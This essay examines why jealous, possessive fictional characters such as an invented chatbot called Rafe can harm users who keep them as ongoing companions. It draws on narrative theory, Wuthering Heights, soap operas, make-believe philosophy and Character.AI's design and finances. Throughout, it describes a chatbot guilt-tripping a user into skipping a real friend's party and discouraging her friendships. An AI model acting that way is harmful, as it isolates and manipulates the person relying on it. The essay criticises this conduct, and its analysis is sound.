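# Why dramatically compelling fictional characters can make harmful ongoing companions

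## Character chatbots and the companions people make of them

A character chatbot is a computer program that converses as a fictional character, such as a vampire from a television series or a billionaire that another user invented. Some people talk to one for an evening, but others return to the same character for months, and it becomes a companion. A companion is a chatbot with which a person has an ongoing friendship, romance or similar bond.

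An invented case shows how a compelling character might make a harmful companion. For two months Joanna has spent most evenings talking to Rafe, a chatbot character whose creator described him as the brooding heir of a shipping family, proud, wounded and possessive. On Friday she types that she won't be around tomorrow because she is going to her friend Hanne's birthday party. Rafe puts down his glass and asks who else will be there. He tells her he had thought Saturdays were theirs, but of course she should go if a room full of strangers matters more.

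This works well as a page of a romance. The reader learns that Rafe is afraid of being left, and looks forward to a quarrel and perhaps a confession. But Hanne and her party are real, so if Joanna stays at home, Hanne has one guest fewer, and nothing that happens later in the story can make up for that.

Two claims about such cases need separate examination. The first is that traits which serve a plot can harm a person who keeps the character as a continuing partner, and settling it takes evidence about people. The second is that developers do not correct this harm by training a chatbot for fidelity, the usual name for how closely its replies match what the character would say and do in the source or description. Researchers who evaluate such systems put weight on staying in character, as Lee and Joseph (2026) observe in their review of the field in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing,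 Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. By that standard, Rafe's reply was faithful and a cheerful "have fun!" would have been a mistake.

The obvious answer to both claims is that Joanna knows Rafe is made up. She and the chatbot are inside a fictional frame, the shared understanding that what is said belongs to a story and makes no real claim on her. Noam Shazeer, who co-founded the platform Character.AI, made a similar appeal in the a16z interview *universally accessible intelligence*. When the interviewer spoke of the standard for an "AI friend", Shazeer suggested seeing it as "AI entertainment" instead and asked, "What standard do you hold a comic book you're reading to?" He was defending a chatbot's freedom to make things up, but the same question applies to how it treats people. The comparison is good as long as the frame holds, but a chatbot, unlike a comic book, can bring up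 Hanne's party.

Character.AI is one of the best documented platforms for such characters. Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, both former Google engineers, founded it in 2021 and opened a public test version the next year; by 2025 it had over 20 million active users and 18 million chatbots, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). In October 2025, after lawsuits that included claims over users' deaths, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s and build other creative features for them (Fortune, 2025). The restriction took effect on 25 November, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), under a procedure that lets a business keep running while a court supervises its sale. It was losing $8 million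 to $9 million a month, CNA reported. On 2 December, after an auction, the company named two buyers in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A new firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition is to take the app, the brand and the models for a bid worth over $32 million ($24.7 million of it in cash, according to CNA), and Disney is to pay $20 million for certain assets, chiefly a licence to some of the technology. As of 5 December neither sale was final. The court hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and state attorneys general had opposed the sale of user data. Under the terms, no under-18 account passes to the buyer, but other existing users keep their characters and chat histories, so an adult's attachment to a character may well continue after the company that hosted it is gone.

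### How a description becomes a speaking character

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "She told him about the party, and he", it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, such as *smiled*, *shrugged* or *frowned*. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has a whole reply. Adding an opening sentence that says the man is jealous doesn't change the model, but it makes *frowned* more likely, because jealous men in the stories the model learned from tend to frown at such news.

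Developers can also alter the model itself. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as several thousand pages of good dialogue, to make the model more likely to produce similar text. Another is to score replies the model writes, then train it so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This score is called the reward signal, and the results depend heavily on what it measures. Rewarding a model for staying in character might produce different behavior from rewarding it for keeping the user typing, and neither score measures whether Joanna went to the party.

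One model can play many characters because text alone can define each one. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers who submit models to the rival platform Chai, describes a submitted model as the "engine" for millions of characters. Those characters differ in their names, personas and example conversations.

On Character.AI, the creator types the text into a form. Kieserman and colleagues recorded the form's fields and limits as of 2025. The entries for Rafe are invented.

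| Field | Limit (characters) | Required | Entry for Rafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 | Yes | Rafe Tallis |
| Tagline | 50 | No | The heir nobody dares to dance with |
| Description | 500 | No | Proud, wounded, possessive. Trusts no one but you. |
| Greeting | 4,096 | Yes | Rafe crosses the ballroom. "You danced with the duke. Twice." |
| Definition | 32,000 | No | A dead brother, a fiancée who left, some sample dialogue |

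All five together make up the character description, in the broad sense of the text that tells the model who it is playing. (The 500-character field with that label is only one part of it.)

Kieserman and colleagues tested whether every field reaches the model by making 40 copies of one character and stating its age, 21, in only one field of each. They used the tagline, description, greeting and definition for ten copies each. When asked their age, 39 copies answered correctly and one refused to answer. So even the tagline, whose main purpose is to help users find the character, shapes the replies. The researchers then made another 50 copies with conflicting ages in different fields and found no consistent order of priority. The more ages a copy contained, the more likely it was to give one that appeared nowhere in the form. A description therefore works more like the opening pages of a manuscript,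 which influence what follows, than like a set of rules. A creator who adds "but he respects her friends" to a page of jealousy can't count on that line to outweigh the rest.

Most creators write very little. Only 33% of the characters that Lee and Joseph collected in 2024 and early 2025 had text in the 500-character field, and only 4% had a definition. One of the most popular, with 333 million chats, was Sukuna, a villain from the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*, whose greeting is "Bow down before me, you fool." Presumably the model supplies the rest of his personality from what it has learned about Sukuna elsewhere. By Lee and Joseph's cautious count, a quarter of the characters come from existing fiction or real-life celebrity. A creator who borrows a character from a novel may get the character's whole temperament, including traits the novelist put there to create conflict in the plot.

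The greeting is the first thing the user reads and the first dialogue the model has to continue. SillyTavern, another tool for running characters, advises creators that the first message fixes the character's style of communication. In the sample greeting on Character.AI's form, a neighbour knocks, explains that his power is out, and then won't leave. This is a good hook, but it introduces the user to a character who ignores their wishes.

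After the greeting, the character's description is only part of what shapes the conversation. Before each reply, the software assembles a prompt, the full text from which the model will continue. James Groeneveld wrote in a post for Character.AI (Groeneveld, in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计 [译]*, a Chinese translation) that the prompt includes the character, the user's persona (what users have written about themselves), pinned memories and the entire conversation history. Other platforms work similarly. JanitorAI's *The Basics* tells creators that personality, scenario, chat memory and user persona stay in the prompt for the whole chat, and warns that too much of this permanent text makes the model lose track of the conversation sooner.

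An older Character.AI guide, *character book*, lists another influence: the character's training from conversations. Users can give replies star ratings, which gradually change how the character responds. This is close to a reward signal, but a rating records only that someone liked a line, not whether they liked it as fiction.

### From a scene to a companion

Character chatbots serve different purposes. Alice the Bully, with 259 million chats in Lee and Joseph's data, opens by bumping into the user and calling them a dweeb. She is written for a single scene, and once the user has fought back or won her over, there isn't much left to do.

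Some characters are made for long stories. "Isekai narrator" (210 million chats) drops the user into a dark space after an accident in the multiverse, and the story can continue for as long as the user keeps inventing. Kieserman and colleagues call this narrative exploration and compare the model's role to a co-author's. Such stories need a memory of places and past events. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes Lorebook, a feature Character.AI introduced for this purpose in 2026, which lets creators attach histories and backstories that carry across chats. A long story may have no planned ending either, but its dangers and betrayals happen to the character the user is playing.

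Users bring their own lives into conversations with a companion. Some products are openly designed for this, such as Replika, which gives each user a single customised chatbot and advertises it as an AI companion that is "always ready to chat". A Character.AI chatbot can become a companion through the way a person uses it, even if its creator didn't write it as one.

Most users don't necessarily end up there. Kieserman and colleagues present their findings as a correction to the popular story about companionship. In the character texts and Reddit posts they studied, they mostly found intimate roleplay that resembles romantic fiction, and co-written adventures. The two overlap, and 63% of the most popular characters began in, or hinted at, an intimate relationship with the user, while 18% were possessive or otherwise unhealthily attached. The researchers read what creators wrote, not the conversations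 that followed, so these figures don't show how many scenes later turned into something else.

Rafe can go from a character in a drama to a companion without anyone editing his description. On the first evening Joanna reads the greeting, plays the woman who danced with the duke, enjoys the jealousy and closes the app. She likes it enough to return. Each new prompt includes the conversation history, so the duke and the quarrel are still there, and she pins the reconciliation as a memory. By the third week the scene has become a long story with a dock strike and a missing will. Then one night she is tired and mentions a bad meeting at work. The model continues the text it has, so Rafe asks about the meeting. *character book* treats this kind of drift as ordinary, giving the example of a character designed for a word game that may simply follow along when the user changes the subject. A few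 weeks later the history contains Joanna's manager, her sister and Hanne, and she opens the app mainly to tell Rafe about her day.

The form still holds the same few lines, but the text around them has changed. In the ballroom, *possessive* applied to a fictional duke. Nothing in the description limits the word to fictional people, so when Joanna mentions Hanne in connection with Saturday evening, a reply that treats Hanne as the next rival is in character. If Joanna gave the ballroom quarrel a high rating, she may have made such replies a little more likely.

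Joanna may have treated Rafe as fiction all along and used Hanne as material, the way novelists use their friends. If so, she will enjoy Rafe's sulk, write him a good comeback and go to the party. But the conversation up to Friday night could read exactly the same if she had come to treat him as a companion, so it is hard for a developer, or a researcher with the transcript, to tell which she is doing.

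## What jealousy and conflict do in a story

Rafe's creator had a good reason to make him possessive. Without that trait, Rafe would watch Joanna's character dance twice with the duke and be glad she was enjoying herself. He would be much better company, but without the conflict his jealousy creates, it is hard to say what should happen next in the story.

A plot usually starts when two people want things that can't both happen. Abbott (2008) argues in *Closure*, a chapter of his introduction to narrative, that almost every narrative of any interest contains a conflict with power at stake. Obstacles stop either side from winning at once, and what each side could lose gives the reader a reason to care who wins. In the *Poetics*, Aristotle observed that when an enemy harms an enemy we feel little beyond the ordinary pity for pain, and he preferred tragedies in which the harm passes between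 people who are close, such as brothers, or a mother and son. Jealousy creates this kind of conflict almost automatically, since a jealous man threatens somebody he loves.

Jealousy also gives the writer a lot of story from one adjective in a 500-character box. It gives Rafe a motive, so he can follow the duke to the docks at midnight and no reader will ask why. It makes him a threat, certainly to the duke and perhaps to her. It also makes him misread what he sees. Suppose she danced with the duke to beg for her brother's release from prison. The reader knows this, but Rafe doesn't, and he is too jealous to ask. When he finally shouts at her, he reveals what he has hidden for years, that his fiancée left him for a man she met at a ball.

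Such scenes produce what Aristotle called *peripeteia*, a sudden reversal of circumstances, and *anagnorisis*, or recognition, a change from ignorance to knowledge. He thought plots were best when the two happened together, as they would if Rafe learned about the imprisoned brother a minute after challenging the duke.

He also wanted plots to end, and he defined an end as something that follows naturally from what came before and needs nothing after it. The philosopher Noël Carroll made this idea more exact in *Narrative Closure* (2007), where he defines closure as the feeling of finality that comes when a story has answered all the questions it made pressing. The most important are what he calls presiding macro-questions, which hold the reader's attention through all or most of the story. Micro-questions cover less ground, and the reader needs answers only to those that bear on the macro-questions.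 A story can therefore stop without ending. In an example from *More on narrative closure* (2016), Peter and Mary run away to marry and set off on a winter's night through woods full of wolves. The story ends if they fall into a frozen pond and die, but not if the narrator stops when they hear Mary's father and the howling wolves.

When a writer aims for closure, a jealous scene serves partly to raise a question that a later scene will answer, such as whether the jealous man will challenge the duke. Carroll points out that some films withhold closure to make a point and are no worse for it.

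### What researchers find when they count words

In *The narrative arc*, Boyd, Blackburn and Pennebaker (2020) looked for these patterns by using computers to track several kinds of words through about 40,000 novels, film scripts and other traditional narratives. Articles and prepositions were most common at the start, where an author has to set the scene, for example by saying that the house was next to the lake. Pronouns and auxiliary verbs became more frequent as the plot got moving. The researchers used words such as "think", "believe", "understand" and "cause" to measure cognitive tension, the mental work people do as they struggle through a conflict. In a typical story, these words start out rare, peak in the middle and then decline, according to the review *Stories in Action*. In TED Talks they keep increasing until the end, perhaps because the speaker wants the audience to go away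 thinking, as one of the researchers suggested in Lancaster University's *Authors’ ‘Invisible’ Words Reveal Blueprint for Storytelling*.

Boyd and his co-authors found no evidence that stories closer to this pattern were more popular. A story's overall shape also seems to be a poor guide to popularity. Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) sorted 1,327 stories from Project Gutenberg, the free online library, into six emotional arcs, such as a steady rise or a rise followed by a fall. *Narrative reversals and story success* (Knight, Rocklage and Bart, 2024) reports that these arcs did not predict success and that turning points, a smaller unit, were better predictors.

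For films, Knight and colleagues scored each word of the subtitles from extremely negative to extremely positive, then averaged the scores over a five-minute window that moved through the film. A reversal is, roughly, when the average stops rising and starts to fall, or the other way round. In *10 Things I Hate About You*, the first comes when a boy who has fallen for the younger of two sisters discovers that she may not date until the elder one does. The average film had about 14 reversals. They used similar methods for television episodes, novels and appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe, and in all four groups, stories with more reversals, and with larger ones, did better.

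| Stories | Number | Measure of success | Fewest to most reversals | Smallest to largest reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3,713 | IMDb rating | +1.4 stars | +0.4 stars |
| TV episodes | 19,339 | IMDb rating | +0.35 stars | +0.30 stars |
| Novels | 8,663 | Project Gutenberg downloads | +110% | +160% |
| Fundraising pitches | 1,133 | Chance of reaching the goal | +39 percentage points | +49 percentage points |

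These figures compare the two extremes of each sample, so they make the effect look larger than it usually is. After controlling for budget, length, genre and several other factors, a film with about three more reversals than average had a rating only 0.085 stars higher. Reversals on their own accounted for about 2% of the variation in film ratings. Still, good shows having good writers probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it also held among episodes of the same series. Episodes of *Yellowstone* with more and larger reversals, for example, did better than its other episodes.

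Knight and colleagues are clear that a study of this kind can't establish cause. Their method also can't distinguish jealousy from other sources of drama, because it only detects swings between happy and unhappy words. A film about a patient who relapses and recovers could score as high as one about a suspicious husband. Even when a jealous husband causes the swings, a high rating shows only that people liked watching him. The same limit applies to the fundraising pitches, whose stories are supposed to be true. Someone whose appeal has many dramatic turns is more likely to get the money, and has quite possibly had a dreadful year, but the donations aren't evidence that the donors want a year like that themselves.

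The researchers also looked for a point beyond which more reversals stop helping, and found none that held across the samples. But they could observe only films that someone had chosen to release, and even the stormiest of those ended after a couple of hours, so the result doesn't show that a character should quarrel as often as possible. In a study of more than 4,000 films, *What Makes Content Engaging?* (Berger, Kim and Meyer, 2016), swings in sentiment went with better ratings, but the effect was stronger in thrillers than in romances. This weakens the case for using such research to justify a stormy romantic companion.

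### Heathcliff in his novel

In Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights* (1847), one possessive man, Heathcliff, drives much of the plot. He is a foundling whom Mr Earnshaw brings home to a farmhouse on the Yorkshire moors. He grows up inseparable from Earnshaw's daughter Catherine, then starts to lose her to Edgar Linton, a mild, wealthy neighbour. When she is fifteen, Heathcliff shows her an almanac he has marked with crosses for the evenings she spent with the Lintons and dots for those she spent with him. She asks whether she should always be sitting with him. Rafe's remark about Saturdays is a mild version of Heathcliff's complaint.

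Catherine then tells the servant Nelly Dean that it would degrade her to marry Heathcliff. He overhears this and leaves before she says how much she loves him. He returns three years later, rich, to find her married to Edgar. He lends her brother Hindley gambling money against the house until he owns it. He elopes with Edgar's sister Isabella, whom he despises. Years after Catherine's death, he holds her daughter captive until she marries his sickly son. If Heathcliff had accepted losing Catherine, the novel could have ended with her wedding, about a quarter of the way through.

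Readers can enjoy all this partly because Brontë put four things between them and Heathcliff. One is an ending. By the last chapters Heathcliff controls both houses and both heirs, but he no longer wants to destroy them, which he himself calls a poor conclusion. He stops eating and dies, and Catherine's daughter plans to marry Hindley's son, whom Heathcliff had kept uneducated out of spite. In Carroll's terms, the presiding questions are whether Heathcliff will ever be reunited with Catherine and what will survive his revenge. Both are settled by the last page, with Heathcliff buried beside Catherine and the young couple's wedding date set. Brontë never explains how he made his money, but the ending is complete without that explanation.

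Almost everything we know about Heathcliff comes from Nelly, a narrator who has known him since he was a child and who by the end wonders whether he is a ghoul or a vampire. She is talking to Lockwood, a tenant who at first took Heathcliff for a capital fellow but soon had to fight off his dogs. Nelly has faults of her own, and critics disagree about how far to trust her, but readers never have to rely on Heathcliff's account alone.

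Within the book, most of the consequences of Heathcliff's behaviour also fall on other people. Isabella is the closest he has to a fan. When Catherine warns her that he is a fierce, pitiless, wolfish man, she puts it down to jealousy. On the night they elope, he hangs her dog. About two months later, she writes to Nelly to ask whether he is a man at all. Heathcliff complains that she had taken him for "a hero of romance". She eventually runs away while pregnant and never returns.

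A reader can make Isabella's mistake and lose nothing, because Heathcliff can't address the reader. He doesn't know her name, can't ask where she was on Saturday, and can't sulk if she stops reading.

All four protections belong to the novel, and Heathcliff can be adapted without them. William Wyler's 1939 film cut the second generation, and with it most of what Heathcliff does to the children, so Laurence Olivier could play him as a wronged and very handsome lover. A character description omits even more, because the form has room for his pride and the almanac but no field for Nelly's narration.

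### Why people like characters they would avoid

Dolf Zillmann's disposition theory is an established account in media psychology of why we take sides in a story. It holds that audiences judge characters morally, come to like the good ones and dislike the bad ones, and enjoy seeing each get what they deserve. This explains Westerns well, but it doesn't easily explain why readers adore Heathcliff. Arthur Raney proposed in 2004 that people often take sides first. They recognize early what kind of story it is and whom they are meant to side with, then excuse that character's behavior. Brontë gives readers plenty of excuses for Heathcliff, who arrives as a ragged, homeless child and is beaten by Hindley for years before he does anything unforgivable.

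*Can Bad Be Good?* (Krause and Rucker, 2020) used data from a website where people take a personality quiz and become fans of fictional characters. It found that users were particularly drawn to villains who resembled them, even though people ordinarily tend to dislike being compared with someone wicked. The paper suggests that a story makes the comparison safe, so a man can see his own ambition in Darth Vader without worrying about what that makes him. This seems plausible, but because the explanation depends on that safety, we can't infer much from it about how the same people would respond to a villain who could comment on their friends.

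Dangerous characters also do more than good ones. Nissen (1992), in *From Antigone to Another World*, a study of American soap operas as drama, describes the villainess as the one who makes things happen, and quotes a maxim from French classical theatre that a happy man has no story. The excitement may be part of the pleasure. Ghasemi, Astvansh and Sepehri (2026) studied content by influencers and other online creators, and found that flips in its emotionality raised the audience's arousal, which raised engagement. Influencer content differs from novels, so this is only indirect support, but it fits the finding that volatile thrillers rate well.

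Abbott offers a more serious reason for wanting conflict in stories. He suggests that depicting conflict may help people in a culture discuss, and possibly resolve, quarrels that could divide them. A reader might similarly use *Wuthering Heights* to think about a possessive former boyfriend or her own temper. So there is a strong case for keeping jealous characters in fiction, even though they aren't nice.

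### Stories that never end

Soap operas manage without an ending, though the Heathcliff example makes one look essential. American daytime soaps ran five days a week, all year, and the longest-running lasted for decades. *Speaking of Soap Operas* (Allen, 1985) describes the soap as one of the few narrative forms built on the impossibility of closure. When CBS took *Love of Life* off the air in 1980, the writers did not try to resolve the story, and it stopped in the middle of the action.

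Soaps also have plenty of jealousy. According to Nissen, their most basic plot structure is the love triangle, in which an old flame or a disapproving father stands between the couple. This can go on for months, until the woman chooses and one of the men gives way, and then the writers need a new obstacle. If possessive characters were harmful merely because their stories went on for years without a conclusion, soaps should have been harming millions of people since the days of radio.

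Soap writers do, however, have substitutes for an ending. One is what Allen calls the "mini-closure", which answers a particular question (she marries him, the baby isn't his) without bringing the whole story closer to a conclusion. Nissen observes that a villainess must eventually reform or the writers must get rid of her.

Soaps also spread conflict across many characters. By Allen's count, a soap has more than forty regulars, and none of them drives the whole story. One character may go through several marriages, amnesia and temporary blindness while the community hardly changes. Brown (1987), in *The Politics of Soaps*, likewise stresses that no plot or character ranks above the others. Five or six plots run at once, so viewers see each quarrel from several sides and can sympathise with everyone in it, which Nissen thinks is one reason for the genre's appeal. A jealous husband is on screen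 for only a few minutes before the show moves to another plot.

His neighbours also talk about him. Allen gives an invented example in which Lucy tells her friend Debbie that she is pregnant by Rick. Debbie tells her husband Chris, and Chris warns his friend Billy not to get too involved with Lucy. New viewers find this repetition maddening because the plot hasn't advanced. Experienced viewers know that Debbie used to be married to Rick and can't have children, so they learn something from how each person takes the news. The gossip serves some of the same purpose as Nelly in *Wuthering Heights*. Whatever Rick does, several people with different interests will have discussed it by the end of the week, and the viewer can weigh his version against theirs.

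The viewer isn't one of those people. The camera style that soaps took from Hollywood makes her, in Allen's description, an unseen observer who takes no part, and she rarely even sees through a character's eyes. Nissen remarks that soap opera characters act on each other by talking. A chatbot's character also acts almost entirely through words, but Rafe says them to Joanna, whereas even the cruellest line in a soap is aimed at another character.

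Viewers still grow attached to these characters. Mary Stuart had been playing Joanne Tate in *Search for Tomorrow* since 1951, and Allen imagines someone who began watching a soap as a teenager and is still watching thirty years later. Nissen cites the critic Martin Esslin's claim that recurring characters can become more real to viewers than most of the people they know. Long, open-ended attachments to fictional characters are therefore much older than chatbots. But a viewer who got tired of Lucy and Rick could miss a month of episodes and catch up in an afternoon, and no character would question her absence.

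## What changes when the reader is the partner and the story does not end

Heathcliff shows his almanac to Catherine, and she, not the reader, has to answer him. Only Joanna can answer Rafe when he complains about Saturdays. His words appear on her phone above an empty text box, and the scene stops until she types something.

Fiction has always been able to address its audience. Philosophy Talk's *Finding Yourself in a Virtual Fiction* points out that an act of a play may open with a speech to the audience, and Jane Eyre tells her reader that she married Rochester. But Jane tells every reader the same thing, and their reactions don't change what happens to her. Rafe is responding to a message Joanna sent a minute ago about a real party she plans to attend.

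Readers also don't normally have to do anything about fictional people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* gives the example of someone who stays in a comfy chair while reading about Tolkien's orcs and giant spiders. A chat only works if the user acts. Joanna can soothe Rafe, tease him or say goodnight, and if she says nothing, he may bring up her silence the next day.

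The narrator has gone too, which is easy to miss because the chat still contains narration, such as "Rafe puts down his glass." But the same model produces that narration from the same prompt as the dialogue, and it describes only what his hand is doing. Nobody like Nelly Dean remarks that he is being unreasonable, or that he was just the same with his fiancée. The nearest thing on Character.AI is a notice in the text box that everything characters say is made up. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) mention it in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* as a company's own acknowledgement that its chatbots are fiction. The notice is the same whether Rafe is charming or cruel, so Joanna, who already knew he isn't real, can't learn from it that he is being unfair.

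### Chatting as a game of make-believe

The philosopher Kendall Walton used a story about a villager called Henry to ask how closed a fictional world is. Henry is at the theatre, sees a villain about to kill the heroine, and leaps on to the stage to save her. In the passage from Walton's 1978 article reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Interloper* (2011), Henry is wrong about the actress, who is in no danger. The character she plays is in danger, but Henry may not be able to help her because he doesn't live in her world. If he can't, the same barrier stops the villain from coming down into the audience and threatening Henry's family.

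Walton went on to explain our engagement with fiction as a game of make-believe, much like children's games. These games use props, objects that determine what the players are to imagine. When children play doctor, a cup may be the stethoscope, and in the game, whoever holds it to a friend's chest is listening to her heart. A novel is also a prop. Dostoevsky wrote that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy, so this is true in the world of *The Idiot*, and a reader who denies it has stopped playing. Players can feel a great deal without believing anything false. A person watching a film about deadly snakes is afraid, but doesn't think there is a snake in the cinema. Walton called such feelings quasi-emotions.

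Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, extended this account to conversational software. The prop is the text on the screen, which Mallory regards as literally meaningless but meaningful within the game, much as the cup is a stethoscope only within the game. Voinea and her colleagues build on this to ask who is responsible when a chatbot's user comes to harm. On their view, Joanna can be hurt by Rafe's sulk without believing that he has feelings. An advantage of this view is that it doesn't require the software to have a mind or its users to be deluded.

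The view that users remain players has good support. Voinea and colleagues collect what several users told journalists. Ayrin, a 28-year-old, set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and asked it to be dominant, possessive and protective. She said she didn't believe Leo was real, but that his effects on her life were. Another woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels. A few interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but they show that people can hold it while caring a lot about the character.

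Fans were writing themselves into stories about their favourite characters long before they could chat with them. *Character.AI and the quest for immersion in fan fiction practices* (2025) treats the platform as a development of this self-insert fiction. People who have written such fiction at length are unlikely to need a reminder that the characters are imaginary.

Users also have more power than readers. A reader who hates how Heathcliff treats Isabella can only close the book, but Joanna can correct Rafe, tell him to be nicer, or have him apologise on his knees to Hanne. A user who does this freely is treating the character more like a puppet than a partner, and if Joanna treats Rafe that way, it's hard to see how his possessiveness would keep her at home.

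Voinea and colleagues compare novels, video games and chatbots in four respects. Their comparison runs roughly as follows.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the content | The author, completely, until publication | The developer sets the rules and can update them; players choose within them | The company sets limits and can change them; the user shapes much of the rest |
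| What kind of fiction it is | Fixed, the same for every reader | Partly fixed, partly responsive | Changes with each message and adapts to one person |
| What the audience does | Reads and interprets | Acts within the game's rules | Helps to write the story |
| How the experience is divided up | Into sittings, with chapters and a last page | Usually into levels or missions, though some online worlds never stop | Often not at all, since it is available at any hour |

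Video games are an important middle case because they show that people can take part in a story and still treat it as fiction. Players have fought, married and betrayed computer characters for decades, and most of them know where the game stops. But a game usually limits what players can bring into it. A jealous elf in a fantasy game may object if the player flirts with the blacksmith, but it can't learn about a birthday in the player's real life, because the game has no place to type it.

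Joanna can type it. The biggest difference between a chat and Henry's theatre is that in a chat the audience can take part in the story. If Rafe is frightened of being left, Joanna can comfort him with words, and in the story he will be comforted. She could also comfort him by staying at home on Saturday, which would make it true in the story that she chose him over the party. She would then miss the real party, even if she knew all along that she was playing. Children who use a cup as a stethoscope still have the cup afterwards, but Joanna cannot get back the Saturday she used as a prop.

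This is why I would ask whether a user is deceived separately from whether she is worse off. The make-believe account tends to combine the two questions.

In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) similarly accept that make-believe helps explain how people use chatbots, but argue that it doesn't settle the ethical worries, which include emotional dependency and loss of autonomy as well as delusion.

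### How the fictional frame weakens

Players can also lose track of the fact that they are playing a game, and some features of companion apps make this easier. Voinea and colleagues call the result "leaky" fiction. A novel has chapter headings and a video game has loading screens that mark where the story starts. A chatbot usually appears in a window that looks like any other messaging app. Joanna's conversation with Rafe has the same bubbles and keyboard as her conversation with her sister, and she may switch between them several times in an evening.

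Memory also weakens the fictional frame. Every reader of *Wuthering Heights* has the same past with Heathcliff, because Brontë wrote it. Joanna's past with Rafe includes parts of her own life, such as what she told him about her mother. If Rafe asks how her mother is, a fictional character is asking about a real person. Intimacy between people depends in large part on this kind of shared history, so a chatbot that recalls it gives a strong impression of a long-standing relationship.

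A reader decides when to pick up a book, but a companion app that sends notifications can start the story itself, even while Joanna is sitting next to Hanne and the cake is coming in. Voinea and colleagues give the example of a chatbot telling a user how much it missed them when they didn't write yesterday. In the story, Rafe spent yesterday waiting. No program was simulating his evening, but Joanna really did spend the day at work, and she now has to decide whether she owes anyone an apology for it.

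References to daily life probably matter most for a possessive character, since they give him real people to be jealous of. They also make it hard to separate what he says as part of the story from what he says about the user's life. "I don't like the way Hanne talks to you" could be a good line for a jealous heir or an opinion about Joanna's friend. Joanna might take it as part of the story at nine o'clock, then lie awake at midnight wondering about her friend.

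Literary scholars have described this state of mind without assuming that anyone is confused. *Social Chatbots and Character* (Bell, 2026) discusses Bernini's term "fictive double awareness", which describes users who know they are the only human in the conversation but partly forget it. Bernini also suggests that users can sense parts of the fiction entering their real surroundings. If that is right, asking Joanna whether she knows Rafe is fictional won't tell a researcher much, because she would truthfully say yes even on the night she stayed home for him.

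Familiarity with fiction might even lower a reader's guard. A University of Exeter news release, *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, suggests that people may be relaxed about the consequences of using chatbots because they are used to make-believe. But they got used to it through books and films, whose characters couldn't ask them for anything.

Ordinary fiction can also be harmful. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men, and researchers later named the influence of such examples the Werther effect. Werther was written by an author, his story ended, and he could not contact readers. These features lower the risk for most readers, but some vulnerable readers may need more protection.

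Voinea and colleagues think that most users will probably manage to keep the fiction apart from their lives, but that children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments are likelier to struggle. They base responsibility on what a prudent company could foresee and prevent. A chatbot company doesn't write the individual lines, but it carries more responsibility than Goethe did because it can watch for harmful patterns and change the product after release, whereas he couldn't alter the copies he had sold. This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it is philosophical, and the paper's claim that companies weaken the fictional frame on purpose is partly an inference from their commercial incentives. A developer might add memory because users complain when a character forgets their name.

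### Two jealous replies a day

Even a mildly jealous character can produce a lot of jealousy if the conversation never ends. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Joanna gets 100 replies a day from Rafe and 2% of them are jealous. That is two a day, or 730 a year. A novel about a jealous man might contain ten jealous scenes, and Joanna would get 73 times that many jealous replies in a year.

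That comparison is a little unfair, because a reply is much shorter than a scene. If a typical quarrel takes five jealous replies, 730 replies make 146 quarrels, or one every two and a half days. That is still almost fifteen times as many as in the novel. But a lighter user could see fewer quarrels than the novel has. Someone who gets 20 replies a day, 0.5% of them jealous, would see about 37 jealous replies a year, or seven quarrels. So the conclusion depends on heavy use at least as much as on the character, and a developer would need real figures for both.

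The same arithmetic shows why a short test could miss the problem. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being jealous, a tester who reads 50 replies has a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing no jealousy. Joanna, who gets 100 replies a day, would have a day without jealousy only about once a week. Short tests are even less reliable in practice because real replies aren't independent, and one jealous line makes the next more likely. A tester may also never mention a friend, and so never start a quarrel.

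The number of replies alone doesn't establish harm, since Joanna might find the hundredth sulk funny, or so boring that she deletes the app. Their subject matters more. If only one in ten of the 730 is about something she really plans to do, a character she is fond of is unhappy about her actual life 73 times a year, or more than once a week.

### When the quarrel starts again

In a finite plot, a quarrel uses up the misunderstanding that caused it. Once Rafe knows about the imprisoned brother, the writer must find a new misunderstanding or let the couple be happy.

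In an open-ended relationship, a quarrel can leave everything as it was. Joanna mentions Hanne, and Rafe goes cold. Joanna is kind and is also rather enjoying herself, so she tells him that no party could replace him. He admits that he was frightened and tells her about the fiancée again, and they have their tenderest conversation of the week, which she pins. The next prompt still describes him as trusting no one but her, and the history now includes a quarrel that led to a lovely evening. When she mentions her sister's wedding in June, the most likely continuation is therefore another quarrel.

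In Carroll's terms, each reconciliation answers a small question (will he forgive her for going?) and leaves the large one open (will he ever trust her?). Soap writers do this too, but they can turn to forty other characters while the couple recovers. Joanna and Rafe have only each other, so their story can only repeat the cycle of conflict and reconciliation.

Joanna may come to look forward to making up with Rafe and start quarrels so that they can. Or she may start avoiding his coldness, first by reassuring him in advance, then by not mentioning her friends, and eventually by seeing them a bit less. This avoidance would be easy to miss in a transcript, because the jealous replies would become rarer as she adapted.

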